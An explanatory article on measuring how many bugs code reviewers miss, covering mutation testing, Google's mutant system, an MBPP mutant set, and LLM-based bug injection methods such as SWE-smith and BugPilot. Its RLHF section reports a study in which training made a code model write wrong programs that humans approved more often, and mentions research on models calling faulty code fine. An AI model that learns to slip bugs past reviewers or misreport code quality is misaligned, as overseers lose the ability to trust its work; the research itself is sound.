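# Inserting known bugs into code to measure how many a reviewer catches

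## Why measuring what a reviewer misses requires bugs known in advance

Code review is the practice of reading code that another person or a machine has written, to find faults in it before it goes into use. It began as a formal procedure with fixed roles and meetings, but most software teams today follow a lighter version. A programmer proposes a change, and one or a few colleagues read it when they have time and comment beside the lines that trouble them. The programmer revises the change and the reviewer looks again, and they repeat this until the reviewer accepts the change and it joins the main body of code (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*).

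People who ask whether code review works usually want to know whether it catches bugs, which are faults that make a program behave incorrectly. Review also teaches newcomers and spreads knowledge of the code through a team.

Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can read and write code, now review it alone or alongside a person. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that developers who work with AI coding tools spend more time reviewing code than writing it, and that human review is falling behind. In a "lights-off" factory, AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. Anyone considering one needs to know what share of the bugs the AI reviewer misses.

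The most direct way to measure how many bugs a reviewer misses is to insert bugs into code, record what and where they are, and count how many of them the reviewer reports.

### Recall and precision

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer finds bugs. Recall is the share of the bugs present that the reviewer reported:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{bugs present that the reviewer reported}}{\text{all bugs known to be present}}$$

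Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that describe real bugs:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{reported bugs that are real}}{\text{all reported bugs}}$$

Suppose a file contains 10 bugs and we have a complete list of them. A reviewer submits nine reports. Six match bugs on the list, and three are false alarms that describe bugs that do not exist. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is 6 out of 9, or 67%.

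Without the list, an engineer could still calculate the same precision by investigating the nine reports and finding the three false alarms. But the engineer could not calculate recall, because the total of 10 bugs came only from the list. If the file had contained 20 bugs, the reviewer might have submitted the same nine reports, and recall would have been 30%. Researchers call such a list the ground truth, meaning a record of what is actually wrong with the code, established independently of the reviewer.

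An incomplete list can also understate a reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer reports a real bug that the list omits, a scorer who trusts the list will count the report as a false alarm.

Recall also needs to be measured alongside precision, since a reviewer can raise recall by reporting more problems. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they found throughout the project that the chance of catching a given bug rose with the number of claims in a critique. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Yang and colleagues therefore count only a reviewer's k highest-ranked findings. Their measure, recall@k, is the share of review tasks in which the known bug appears among those findings. They tested Claude Opus 5, their strongest model, on bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was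 merged. Its recall on the same bugs rose from 48.3% when only the top finding counted to 79.6% for the top five and 86.0% for the top ten.

### What review records leave out

Recall cannot be calculated from the years of review comments that software teams keep, because each comment concerns something a reviewer noticed. A bug that the reviewer overlooked produced no comment, so the comments can be used to count the 6 in the example above but not the 10.

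The archive also mixes the 6 with comments that aren't about bugs. Yang and colleagues gathered about 1.4 million comment threads from popular open-source projects and discarded the obviously unhelpful ones, such as threads by automated accounts or very short remarks. They then drew a sample of 8,639 and had a language model remove threads that did not concern a bug, such as those about style, naming, minor quibbles, or worries that the code's author had explained away. Only 865 remained, about one in ten. Several earlier benchmarks nonetheless use human comments as the answer key and score a model by how closely its review matches them, so a model gains nothing, and may lose marks, for pointing out a real bug that the human reviewer missed.

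Bugs that surface later fill part of the gap, because someone can trace the fix back to the change that caused the bug. Yang and colleagues use such bugs for half of their public benchmark and bugs that reviewers caught for the other half. As the researchers point out, human reviewers "catch" 50% of the bugs because of how they built the benchmark. Their pipeline found the two kinds in nearly equal numbers, 49.7% against 50.3%, but that ratio would shift in a project with stricter or laxer review. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

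A second reader may not supply the missing denominator, the total number of bugs, because two people who agree that an answer is fine may share a blind spot. McAleese and colleagues have a result that bears on this, though most of their material was not code. They ran their critic model on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first human rater had marked "flawless". When the critic named a problem, they showed the critique to a person and asked for a new rating. In 24% of those cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The gap somewhat overstates the difference, since the 24% covers only answers where the critic had raised a problem.

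Researchers who build automatic bug-finding tools had the same problem earlier. In *LAVA*, a 2016 paper on adding security flaws to programs automatically, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues complained that people evaluated a tool by what it found when run, and judged one technique better than another if it found more. Nobody could tell how many bugs either had missed. They also considered false alarms unmeasurable, which is fair where a tool produces more reports than anyone can check by hand.

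### Where known bugs come from

There are three ways to obtain bugs whose existence is certain before the review begins.

One way to get bugs known in advance is to insert them. A person or program adds faults to code on purpose and records them. The experimenter can create as many bugs as the experiment needs and knows exactly where each one is and what it does, but cannot be sure that they resemble the mistakes programmers really make.

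Another way to get known bugs is to find a fix in a project's history and trace it back to the change that introduced the fault. These are natural bugs, which a programmer or a model introduced unintentionally, and they occur in real code. However, this method misses every bug that nobody noticed, and it loses some accuracy because the tracing can attribute a fault to a harmless cleanup of a line that was already faulty.

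The remaining way is to have experts read code that contains natural errors and label what they find. This works for whatever kind of code the researcher cares about, including code a model wrote last week, but it takes a lot of expert time and yields only the bugs the experts can find.

Sources of known bugs differ widely in the effort they require. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues cite earlier researchers who needed about six months to assemble fourteen well-documented historical bugs with inputs that trigger them. Public collections also become less useful over time, because toolmakers can tune their tools to the bugs in them. Conference slides on the same project, *LAVA* by Leek, Hulin and colleagues (2016), grade the sources by cost, realism and yield. Bugs found by accident are realistic but very few, wholly synthetic programs are plentiful and low in cost but unrealistic, and injecting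 bugs into existing programs falls in between.

Selection is a subtler problem, and it affects both kinds of natural bug. McAleese and colleagues kept one set of answers that the original rater had scored low, explaining a clear fault, and another set into which they had paid people to insert bugs. The natural bugs were easier to find and less severe on average, which is unsurprising because a person had already caught every one. A reviewer's recall on such bugs will tend to overstate the share of all bugs the reviewer would catch.

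Inserted bugs avoid that filter, but only if they are made with care. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues require that bugs used for evaluation take little effort to make, can occur at any point in the program's run, and fit into realistic logic. Each bug must also come with an input that proves it exists, and it must be triggered by only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since otherwise anyone could find it by running the program.

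Even carefully inserted bugs can differ from natural ones in ways that affect detection. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a detector that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier research, this kind of detector had identified flawed programs almost without error when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on flawed programs from a model that had gone through ordinary training. This result applies only loosely to code review, because the detector reads activations rather than code and the deliberate flaws came from a specially trained model rather than someone editing code. Still, it is a reason for caution about any result that rests on planted bugs alone.

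### Why a missed bug matters in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people rating a model's answers. Developers use those ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate a new answer. They then adjust the first model, over many rounds, toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

When a model's answer is a program, the person who rates it is reviewing code. A bug lowers the score only if the rater notices it. Otherwise the program scores as high as correct code would, and training reinforces whatever produced the bug. If certain kinds of bug regularly get past raters, training will tend to replace the bugs people spot with ones they miss. McAleese and colleagues call people's ability to judge model output a fundamental limit on the method, and their work on critics is an attempt to raise it.

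Wen and colleagues tested whether the effect shows up in practice. They took a small open model that writes code and trained it further on competition-style programming problems. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, which the researchers used as ground truth, counting a program as correct only if it passed them all. Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training, on 250 sampled problems. The students had ten minutes per program, could run the code and write their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it.

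After the training, the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The students approved 47.9% of the incorrect programs, up from 29.6%. Counting each incorrect program as one bug, their recall fell from about 70% to about 52%. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The incorrect programs now had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. They also contained fewer of the common mistakes that the students looked for first, and they often passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote.

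Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this stand-in after a pilot study in which people judged programs by writing a couple of simple tests. Its results matched human judgements almost as well as two people's judgements matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). The programming result therefore shows what happens when training rewards code for passing a shallow check like the ones people make, which is close to, but not the same as, training on people's own ratings. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because with ten judges the increase in their error rate only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.049). In the parallel experiment on reading comprehension, which did use reward models built from human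 judgements, the share of wrong answers that people accepted also rose, by about 24 percentage points.

Wen and colleagues could count the misses because their problems came with thorough tests. Most code that people ask an assistant to write comes without such tests. With that code in mind, McAleese and colleagues paid people to insert bugs into model-written answers, so that they would have known bugs for training and testing a critic.

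### From error seeding to tampering

The idea of planting faults is much older than language models. In the 1970s software engineers practised error seeding, in which they added artificial errors to a program and used the share that testers found to estimate how many genuine errors remained. Demillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that tests which uncover simple errors are often effective at uncovering much more complex ones, which they called the coupling effect. That observation became a main support of mutation testing, in which a tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small artificial fault, and checks how many of the copies the tests expose. In 2016 LAVA automated the planting of security flaws. It could add a serious memory error to a program of 13,000 lines in about 15 seconds, and in a first trial two existing bug-finding tools detected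 fewer than 2% of the bugs it had planted. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of answers and tested them on subtle, misleading errors. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, who name that work as their closest predecessor, used larger models, trained them from human feedback, and had contractors plant errors in ChatGPT's answers to real programming requests.

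## Making bugs by rule: mutation operators

The simplest way to put a known bug into code is to have a program change the code by a rule, such as swapping one operator for another or deleting a line, and record where it made the change. The technique comes from mutation testing, which software engineers use to grade a set of tests. In his Yale doctoral thesis, *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data*, Budd (1980) credits the idea to his adviser, Richard Lipton.

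A tool takes a program that passes all its tests, changes it in one place, and runs the tests on this mutant. If at least one test fails, testers say that the tests have killed the mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived, and it marks a specific fault that the tests would let through. The tool repeats this for hundreds or thousands of mutants and reports the mutation score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that at least one test kills}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

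Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Testers exclude these equivalent mutants from the mutation score when they can identify them.

The formula has the same form as recall, but it counts bugs caught by tests instead of by a reviewer. An experimenter can measure reviewers by giving them the mutants to read instead of running tests, though several things that are true of tests don't apply to reviewers.

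### Why small changes were supposed to be enough

A program can be wrong in endless ways, but mutation testing tries only the versions that are one small edit away from the original. Two assumptions are meant to justify this restriction.

In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues consider only programs written by a competent programmer who understood the task well. They assume that if such a program is wrong, it is "close" to a correct one. This assumption, called the competent programmer hypothesis, makes a misplaced comparison or a missing line a reasonable model of a mistake.

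The other is the coupling effect, the idea that tests that catch simple errors also tend to catch complex ones. DeMillo and colleagues offered it as a way to save work, since a tester who trusts it need not invent complex faults.

The coupling effect is plausible for tests because a test compares the code's output with the expected output, so a wrong output fails the test whether the cause is one wrong character or a misread requirement. A reviewer has to find the fault by reading the code. Noticing ">" where ">=" belongs takes close attention to one line, while noticing that the programmer misunderstood the requirement takes knowledge of what the code is for, and a reviewer may be good at one and poor at the other. Recall on mutants is therefore evidence about small, local mistakes, and extending it to larger faults needs separate evidence.

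### The main families of operators

A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of change. Mothra, an early system for Fortran programs, had 22 of them. Google's system needs only five, all of which go back to Mothra, and applies them in ten programming languages. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, list them:

- Arithmetic operator replacement turns `a + b` into `a - b`, `a * b`, or just `a`.
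- Relational operator replacement turns `a > b` into `a >= b`, `a < b`, or simply "true".
- Logical connector replacement turns "a and b" into "a or b", or into one of the two alone.
- Unary operator insertion negates a condition or adds one to a variable.
- Statement block removal deletes a statement or a whole block.

Other tools also change constants, such as 10 to 11, or shift the ends of a range by one.

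An operator that suits one codebase may be useless in another. Google left out the operator that inserts an absolute value because it mostly acted on times and counts, which are already positive, so its mutants weren't useful to developers.

Operators also differ in how often they apply. Almost any line can be deleted, but arithmetic replacement works only on lines that contain arithmetic. Of the 16.9 million mutants that Petrović and colleagues counted, 68% were deletions and 1.8% were arithmetic replacements.

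### Six mutants of one function

For example, a function might calculate what a customer owes. It should take 10 off for members whose basket comes to 100 or more, then subtract the value of any coupon, and never return less than zero. All amounts are whole numbers.

```python
def amount_due(prices, member, coupon):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    if member and total >= 100:
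        total = total - 10
    total = total - coupon
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
    return total
```

Each row of the table shows one change to this function. The input column gives the prices, whether the customer is a member, and the coupon. The last column is a judgement based on reading the code, not on an experiment.

| Operator | Change | Input that exposes it | Correct result | Mutant's result | How visible to a reader |
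|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `total + price` becomes `total - price` | [30], no, 0 | 30 | 0 | Obvious: a basket total should not subtract prices |
| Relational | `>= 100` becomes `> 100` | [60, 40], yes, 0 | 90 | 100 | Hard: both versions read naturally, and only the words "or more" in the rules decide between them |
| Logical | `and` becomes `or` | [30], yes, 0 | 30 | 20 | Moderate: a reader who puts the condition into words will notice it |
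| Unary | `member` becomes `not member` | [120], yes, 0 | 110 | 120 | Fairly obvious: the discount goes to the wrong people |
| Constant | `total - 10` becomes `total - 11` | [120], yes, 0 | 110 | 109 | Invisible without the rules, easy with them |
| Block removal | `if total < 0` and the line under it disappear | [3], no, 5 | 0 | −2 | Hard: no line is wrong, and the reader must think of a coupon worth more than the basket |

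Suppose the function comes with three tests: a non-member with a basket of 30 and a coupon of 5 owes 25, a member with a basket of 120 owes 110, and a non-member with a basket of 3 and a coupon of 5 owes nothing. Together these tests run every line, and they kill four of the six mutants, a mutation score of 67%. The `>` mutant survives because no test has a basket of exactly 100, and the `or` mutant survives because no test has a member with a small basket or a non-member with a large one. Changing `total < 0` to `total <= 0` would give an equivalent mutant, since it only replaces zero with zero.

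How easily an input exposes a fault doesn't reliably predict how easily a reader sees it. Any member with a large basket exposes the constant mutant, but a reviewer without the pricing rules can't know that 11 is wrong. The `or` mutant passes all three tests, but someone who reads the condition aloud may well notice the error.

### From a failing test to a written comment

A test either kills a mutant or does not, so nobody has to interpret the result. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, relied on this in experiments where language models wrote tests to kill mutants, so no model had to judge another model's work. A reviewer, however, writes a comment, and someone must decide whether it identifies the fault. For example, "Check this condition" next to the discount line might or might not count.

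Reviewers can also raise false alarms, unlike the tests in mutation testing. Those tests all pass on the original program before the mutants are made, so a failure on a mutant means the mutation changed something. For this reason, Otterson's procedure discarded model-written tests that failed on correct code. Nobody can filter a human or model reviewer in the same way, and a reviewer who objects to everything would "detect" every mutant. An experimenter therefore also needs to show the correct version, to other reviewers or at another time, and count the objections to it.

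The mutant also needs to be part of a larger change, because in ordinary review a fault is somewhere inside a change that does something useful. A tool makes the mutant by editing finished code, so reviewers shown only that edit would see a one-character change from `>=` to `>` with no apparent purpose and nothing else to review.

So the experimenter starts from a real change and mutates only lines that the change adds or rewrites. Suppose a programmer is adding coupons to a version of `amount_due` that had none. The change adds the `coupon` parameter, the line that subtracts it, and the check for a negative total. Deleting that check creates a natural-looking bug, as if the programmer had forgotten that a coupon can be larger than the total. The `>` mutant doesn't fit here because it alters the discount line, which is older code that the change has no reason to touch.

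Reviewers also need the specification or a description of the change. Without the pricing rules, the constant mutant measures nothing about their skill.

### Mutants in code review at Google

Google already puts mutants in front of people during code review, which can look like the experiment just described. It serves a different purpose.

When a developer sends a change for review, the system that Petrović and colleagues describe finds the changed lines that at least one test runs. It skips lines where a mutant would be pointless, such as logging lines, and makes at most one mutant on each of the others. It then runs the tests, which kill 87.5% of the mutants. The system picks some of the survivors at random, up to seven times the number of files in the change, and shows them beside the code to the author and the reviewers. Each has a "Please fix" link, which a reviewer can use to ask the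 author for a better test, and a "Not useful" link.

The system generated 16.9 million mutants from 776,740 changes and displayed about 2.1 million of them. Developers at first considered 15% of the displayed mutants productive. That share rose to 89% after engineers turned the developers' complaints into more than a hundred rules about which code to skip. These ratings come only from people who clicked a link. In the main dataset, they covered 66,798 mutants, about 3% of those displayed, and people who click may differ from those who ignore the message.

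Google doesn't compute a mutation score, because its code base of about two billion lines is too large to mutate in full and the company found no way to present a single ratio that developers could act on. The 87.5% isn't a mutation score, because it covers only some of the possible mutants, the ones that the system generated.

The mutants seem to change how people test. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) compared files in projects that used the system with files in projects that had only a coverage report, which shows which lines the tests run. In the median change, developers who saw mutants altered one block of test code between sending the change and merging it, while those who saw only the coverage report altered none. The more often a file had shown mutants before, the more test code developers changed along with it (a rank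 correlation of 0.9), while the coverage-only files showed a weak trend the other way (−0.24). Projects opted in to the system, so teams that already cared about testing may account for part of the gap. The pattern held when the researchers checked some rival explanations, such as differences in how the two samples were drawn.

All of these figures measure tests, not reviewers. The system labels each mutant openly, and the mutant is never part of the code up for approval. A reviewer who clicks "Please fix" is agreeing that a test should catch a fault they have been shown, so the clicks don't measure whether reviewers would have found the fault unaided.

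Parts of Google's mutation system are still useful for a reviewer experiment, especially the restriction to changed lines. The rules about which code to skip need reconsidering, though. Google skips deadlines and waiting times because unit tests rarely check them, but a reviewer could reasonably be expected to notice an absurdly long timeout.

### Choosing which mutants to show

A computer can run tests on thousands of mutants, but a person can review perhaps a few dozen pieces of code before tiring, so an experimenter has to sample the mutants. The sampling method affects the measured catch rate. In 5,000 sampled changes at Google, the five operators could make a median of 820 mutants per change. Allowing only one mutant per line cut the median to 77, and also skipping uninteresting lines cut it to 7.

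Near-duplicate mutants are the main danger. In `amount_due`, `total > 100` and `total >= 101` are the same program when amounts are whole numbers. Less exact copies are a problem too. The second Google study found that if the tests kill one mutant on a line, they will most likely kill the others, and if one survives, the others probably will too. The study didn't test readers, but the same should broadly apply to them. Someone who checks the discount line against the rules will catch most of its mutants, and someone who skims it will miss most of them, so ten mutants of that line are closer to one observation than to ten.

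Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. If a sample of $n$ mutants comes in groups of $m$ from the same function, and the outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, the sample carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent mutants. Take 200 mutants, ten from each of 20 functions, with a correlation of 0.5, a value picked for illustration. The effective sample is 200 / 5.5, or about 36. If measured recall is 60%, the usual 95% margin of error for 200 independent mutants would be about 7 percentage points either way. For 36 it is about 16. An experimenter who ignored the grouping might announce a difference between two reviewers that the data can't support.

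Taking one mutant per function removes most of the problem, but the experiment then needs many more functions, each with its own change and description.

The sample also needs a balance of operators. Google's mixture is about two-thirds deletions because deletion applies almost everywhere. A random draw from all possible mutants would therefore mostly test whether reviewers notice missing code. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of deletions and 80% of everything else. The same reviewer's overall recall would be about 53% on Google's mixture and 72% on a sample with equal numbers from each of the five operators.

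To get a balanced sample, it helps to start with the scarcest operator. The experimenter lists the functions that contain a site for each operator, assigns functions to arithmetic mutants first, since few contain arithmetic, and assigns deletions last. The experimenter then picks a site at random within each function. Neither a balanced nor an unbalanced sample has the natural mix of bugs, so it is better to report recall separately for each operator and let readers reweight the figures for the kind of code they care about.

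### A set of 7,358 mutants from MBPP

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, wanted many Python functions, some correct and some buggy, to study whether training makes a model claim that faulty code is fine. They started with MBPP, a public collection of 974 short programming problems, each with a one-sentence specification, a reference solution and tests.

Each mutant differs from a reference solution in one place. The mutation operators swap comparisons, arithmetic signs and "and"/"or", shift constants, ranges and indices by one, and drop conditions. A mutant was kept only if it failed at least one hidden test, which the reviewer doesn't see, and the reference solution passed all the hidden tests. That left 7,358 bugs over 726 problems, about ten per problem.

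The set is split by problem, so no function appears in both parts. The training part covers 545 problems and has 11,076 items, half buggy and half correct. There are fewer correct programs than mutants, so each correct program appears several times to match the number of its mutants. The held-out part, used for measurement, covers the other 181 problems. It has at most two mutants per problem, 337 in all, each paired with a copy of the correct solution.

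The cap on mutants per problem reduces near-duplication but doesn't eliminate it. Bottman and Oblomkov give a standard error of up to 2.7 percentage points for the 337 programs, which assumes that all 337 are independent. If the two mutants of a problem always had the same outcome, that maximum would be about 3.8 points. If they had kept about ten mutants per problem and those always had the same outcome, a standard error calculated as if the programs were independent would have been about three times too small.

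The reviewer in their set-up is a small language model. It receives the specification and one function, and labels the function either correct or buggy. If it labels the function buggy, it also gives a counterexample, which is one call to the function. A program runs that call on both the reference solution and the function under review. It accepts the counterexample if the reference runs without error and the function under review returns a different value, crashes or takes too long.

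One held-out problem asks for the n-th term of an arithmetic progression. The reference computes `a + (n - 1) * d`, and the mutant has 2 in place of 1. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, the reference returns 9 and the mutant returns 7, so that call is a valid counterexample. A test with any non-zero step would kill this mutant. Yet a 3-billion-parameter coding model, already fine-tuned on such examples, labelled the mutant correct in its single most likely answer after reading the code. In eight further answers drawn at random, it produced a valid counterexample three times.

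Before any fine-tuning, the same coding model labeled 62% of the held-out buggy programs buggy, which would be its recall if a verdict alone counted as detection. It also labeled 29% of the correct programs buggy. The paired copies matter because a model that labeled 29% of programs buggy at random would have caught 29% of the bugs. Of the counterexamples the coding model gave, 61% were valid.

Counting a bug as caught only when the reviewer gives an input that makes the code fail avoids arguments over what a comment meant, but it measures something slightly different from review. A reviewer who wrote "this should be n minus 1" without giving an input would get no credit. A model that labeled every program buggy and gave an ordinary input each time would often get credit by luck, since many of these mutants presumably fail on ordinary inputs.

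The hidden-test filter removes equivalent mutants, but it also removes any real bug that the tests miss. Google's system instead keeps the mutants that survive the tests. Bugs that tests miss are arguably more important for measuring a reviewer, because review may be the only chance to catch them before they reach users. But a surviving mutant may not be a bug, so an experimenter must first prove by means other than the existing tests that it changes the program's behaviour.

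MBPP functions are also very short and self-contained. The reviewer sees the whole function and its specification, with no surrounding change to understand and no other files to consult, so recall on this set is likely to be higher than the same reviewer would achieve on a change to a large project.

Rules still have one advantage over asking a language model to write the bugs. Otterson chose mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python, so that the faults would not depend on any of the models under test. A model may find its own bugs unusually easy or unusually hard to recognise. A rule that turns `>=` into `>` avoids this problem, but it doesn't take into account what the function is for, so it cannot produce a bug that comes from misunderstanding the task.

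## Asking language models to write bugs

Programmers misread what code is for, call the wrong function, or change one file and forget another that depends on it. Language models make the same mistakes, and since 2024 several research groups have used them to write the bugs.

Most of these groups wanted bugs for training models to repair code, not for measuring reviewers. Nearly all of them confirm a bug by running the project's existing tests on the altered code and keeping the alteration if at least one test that used to pass now fails. Their procedures differ in how they get a model to write the bug, which largely determines the kind of bug they get.

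### Editing a chosen spot

The method closest to rule-based mutation still uses rules to choose where to edit, but has a model write the replacement code. *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2024) does this for JavaScript. The tool finds the conditions of if-statements and loops, the other parts of loop headers, and the objects and arguments in function calls. It replaces one of these fragments at a time with the word PLACEHOLDER, then gives a model the surrounding code and the original fragment and asks for three buggy replacements, each with a short explanation of how it would change the program's behaviour.

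One test project compresses folders. In 2022 a user complained that it required write access to a folder it only needed to read. On the line that caused the complaint, the model suggested requiring write access instead of read access. StrykerJS, a widely used rule-based tool for the same language, has no operator for this kind of change.

The model made 9,967 suggestions for 13 projects. About 29% were not valid code, and a few per cent repeated the original or another suggestion, which left 6,712 mutants. The projects' tests killed 48% of these, another 5% ran past the time limit, and 47% survived. Two of the researchers then examined up to 50 survivors per project, 517 in all. They judged that 403 changed the program's behaviour and 105 were equivalent to the original, and they could not decide on the other 9. Only 5 of 430 survivors from StrykerJS were equivalent. About one in five of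 the model's surviving mutants was therefore not a bug, and a reviewer who rightly passed over it would be scored as missing one. The prompt had asked the model to explain the effect of every suggestion, so a model's own explanation is poor confirmation that a change is a bug.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, give the model a whole Python function and ask for a new version with a subtle logical bug that will break existing tests. Each request includes three hints drawn at random from a list, such as mishandling an empty input or hiding an error behind a default value. The prompt also forbids comments about the bug, because the model otherwise tended to add comments pointing it out. The researchers run the tests to confirm each bug and discard any candidate that makes the tests run for more than two minutes.

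### Rewriting a function from its description

SWE-smith's other main mode deletes the body of a function, leaves its name, parameters and the comment that describes it, and has the model write the function again without asking it for a bug. Many of the new versions work. The ones that break an existing test contain mistakes the model made by accident.

The `amount_due` function from the previous section gives members 10 off a basket of 100 or more and then subtracts any coupon. A model working from a loosely worded description might subtract the coupon first. A member with a basket of 105 and a coupon of 10 would then owe 95 instead of 85, because the coupon would bring the total below 100 before the function checked for the discount. Every line would look reasonable, and the fault would be in the order of two steps. Strictly speaking, this is a natural bug, since nobody intended it, but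 an experimenter can produce such bugs on demand.

The table gives SWE-smith's figures for these two modes, for rule-based edits, and for a mode that undoes past changes. Yield is the share of candidates that break at least one test. The cost per confirmed bug is the cost per candidate divided by the yield.

| How SWE-smith makes the bug | Yield | Cost per candidate | Cost per confirmed bug | Lines changed (median) |
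|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model edits a function to add a bug | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 0.7¢ | 3 |
| Model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 11¢ | 24 |
| Model undoes a past change | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 16¢ | 14 |
| Rule-based edit | 40.2% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An accidental bug costs about sixteen times as much as a deliberate one, but still only 11 cents. The 65% of rewrites that broke no test include both correct code and code with faults the tests don't check for, and the yield figure doesn't show how much there is of each.

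Some evidence suggests that the accidental bugs are worth the extra money. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 SWE-smith bugs of each kind, had a strong model repair them, and trained a small model on equal numbers of the successful repairs. They tested the small model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. It resolved 8.8% of them after training on rewrites, 5.7% after deliberate edits, 8.6% after rule-based edits and 9.2% after undone changes. The margins of error are between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so only the result for deliberate edits is distinguishable from the others, and not by much. The test is also indirect, because a bug can be useful for training a model to fix code without resembling the bugs a reviewer sees.

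### Adding a feature and keeping the accidents

When a model rewrites a single function, its mistakes are limited to that function. Many real bugs come from a change that works on its own but breaks something elsewhere. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, tried to reproduce such bugs with an agent, a language model running in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and executing commands. In their method, FeatAdd, they asked the agent to think of a new feature for an existing project and build it without breaking what already worked. When the finished feature broke an existing test, they saved the code as a buggy version.

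In BugInstruct, the comparison method, the same agent was told to put a bug into the project on purpose. Its bugs clustered in a few types, mainly mistakes in tracking a program's state and accidental changes to shared data. FeatAdd's bugs were spread more evenly across types and came closer to the mix in real projects, although a language model sorted the bugs into types.

FeatAdd's bugs have a more natural origin than BugInstruct's, but they sit inside much larger changes. The average FeatAdd change touched 4.2 files and came to 4,376 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The average BugInstruct change touched 1.3 files and came to 435 tokens, much closer to the 1.2 files and 394 tokens of the real cases in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of the FeatAdd bugs, 54.6% of the BugInstruct bugs and 65.9% of a sample from SWE-smith. GPT-4o was an exception, repairing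 a larger share of the FeatAdd bugs (18.5%) than of the BugInstruct bugs (13.4%).

An agent asked to invent and build a feature uses many tokens, and it often succeeds, which leaves no bug. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on the same files by the number of tokens used per bug. FeatAdd, the feature-building method, used about 2.29 million, while rewriting functions used 35,000 to 63,000 and deliberate edits used 4,000 to 10,000, depending on the model. FeatAdd also had a substantially lower yield than the other methods.

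A failing test is weaker evidence of a bug when the model was asked to add a feature, because the feature can legitimately change what the program should do and leave the old test out of date. Telling the model to preserve existing behaviour reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, so a person still has to check whether the code is wrong.

### Reversing real fixes

Undoing a past bug fix restores a real bug. SWE-smith's fourth mode picks an old change to a project and tries to undo it in the current version of the code. A mechanical undo usually fails because the surrounding lines have moved since, so a language model rewrites the affected files to achieve the same result. Each past change can supply only one bug this way, and the bug has to go back in its original location.

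Chen and colleagues instead trained a model on past bug fixes so that it could insert similar bugs into new code. They filtered more than 134,000 recorded fixes, balanced the types of bug, and kept 13,407 from 688 projects. They turned each fix into a training example that begins with the fixed file and ends with the edit that brings the bug back. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, learned to produce such edits when given a complete correct file, and to choose where to make them.

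A second version, SWE-at-Scale+, splits the job between two models. The trained model describes a change in plain English, and another model makes it. The researchers present the description as an ordinary request, without revealing that the result will be a bug, so that the second model's own bug-writing habits do not influence it.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on the files behind the SWE-bench Verified cases, allowing each method up to five attempts per file. A file counted as a success if an attempt broke a previously passing test and a person judged the edit non-trivial. Emptying a function, for example, counted as trivial. They call the share of successful files the usability rate.

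Three software engineers, each with at least three years' experience, judged realism by comparing every synthetic bug and its report with a real bug from the same code. Each engineer chose the one they would be more likely to meet in their work, and the majority choice was used. If the engineers couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the synthetic bug about half the time.

| Method | Usability rate | Engineers preferred the synthetic bug |
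|---|---|---|
| SWE-at-Scale | 72.6% | 55.9% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 94.0% | 61.2% |
| Rewriting functions (best result) | 72.2% | 51.8% |

The plain version of SWE-at-Scale beat rewriting by only four points on preference. If the engineers rated every usable bug, each of those two methods had about 360 comparisons, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. The lead of SWE-at-Scale+ is too large to be explained by chance. Deliberate edits scored well below all three.

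These usability rates are not comparable with SWE-smith's yields, because each file was allowed five attempts. If every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success, 72.2% after five attempts would mean about 23% per attempt, and 94.0% would mean about 43%.

A preference above 50% does not mean the synthetic bugs are more realistic than real ones, because real bugs can be strange and the engineers were choosing what seemed typical. The engineers also saw the bug report, so they were judging how a bug looks once someone has pointed it out. The synthetic bugs are also much harder to repair. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 69.6% of the real cases but 31.7% of those from SWE-at-Scale and 16.8% of those from SWE-at-Scale+. Part of that gap may be because the model had seen the real cases in training, since they have been public for years.

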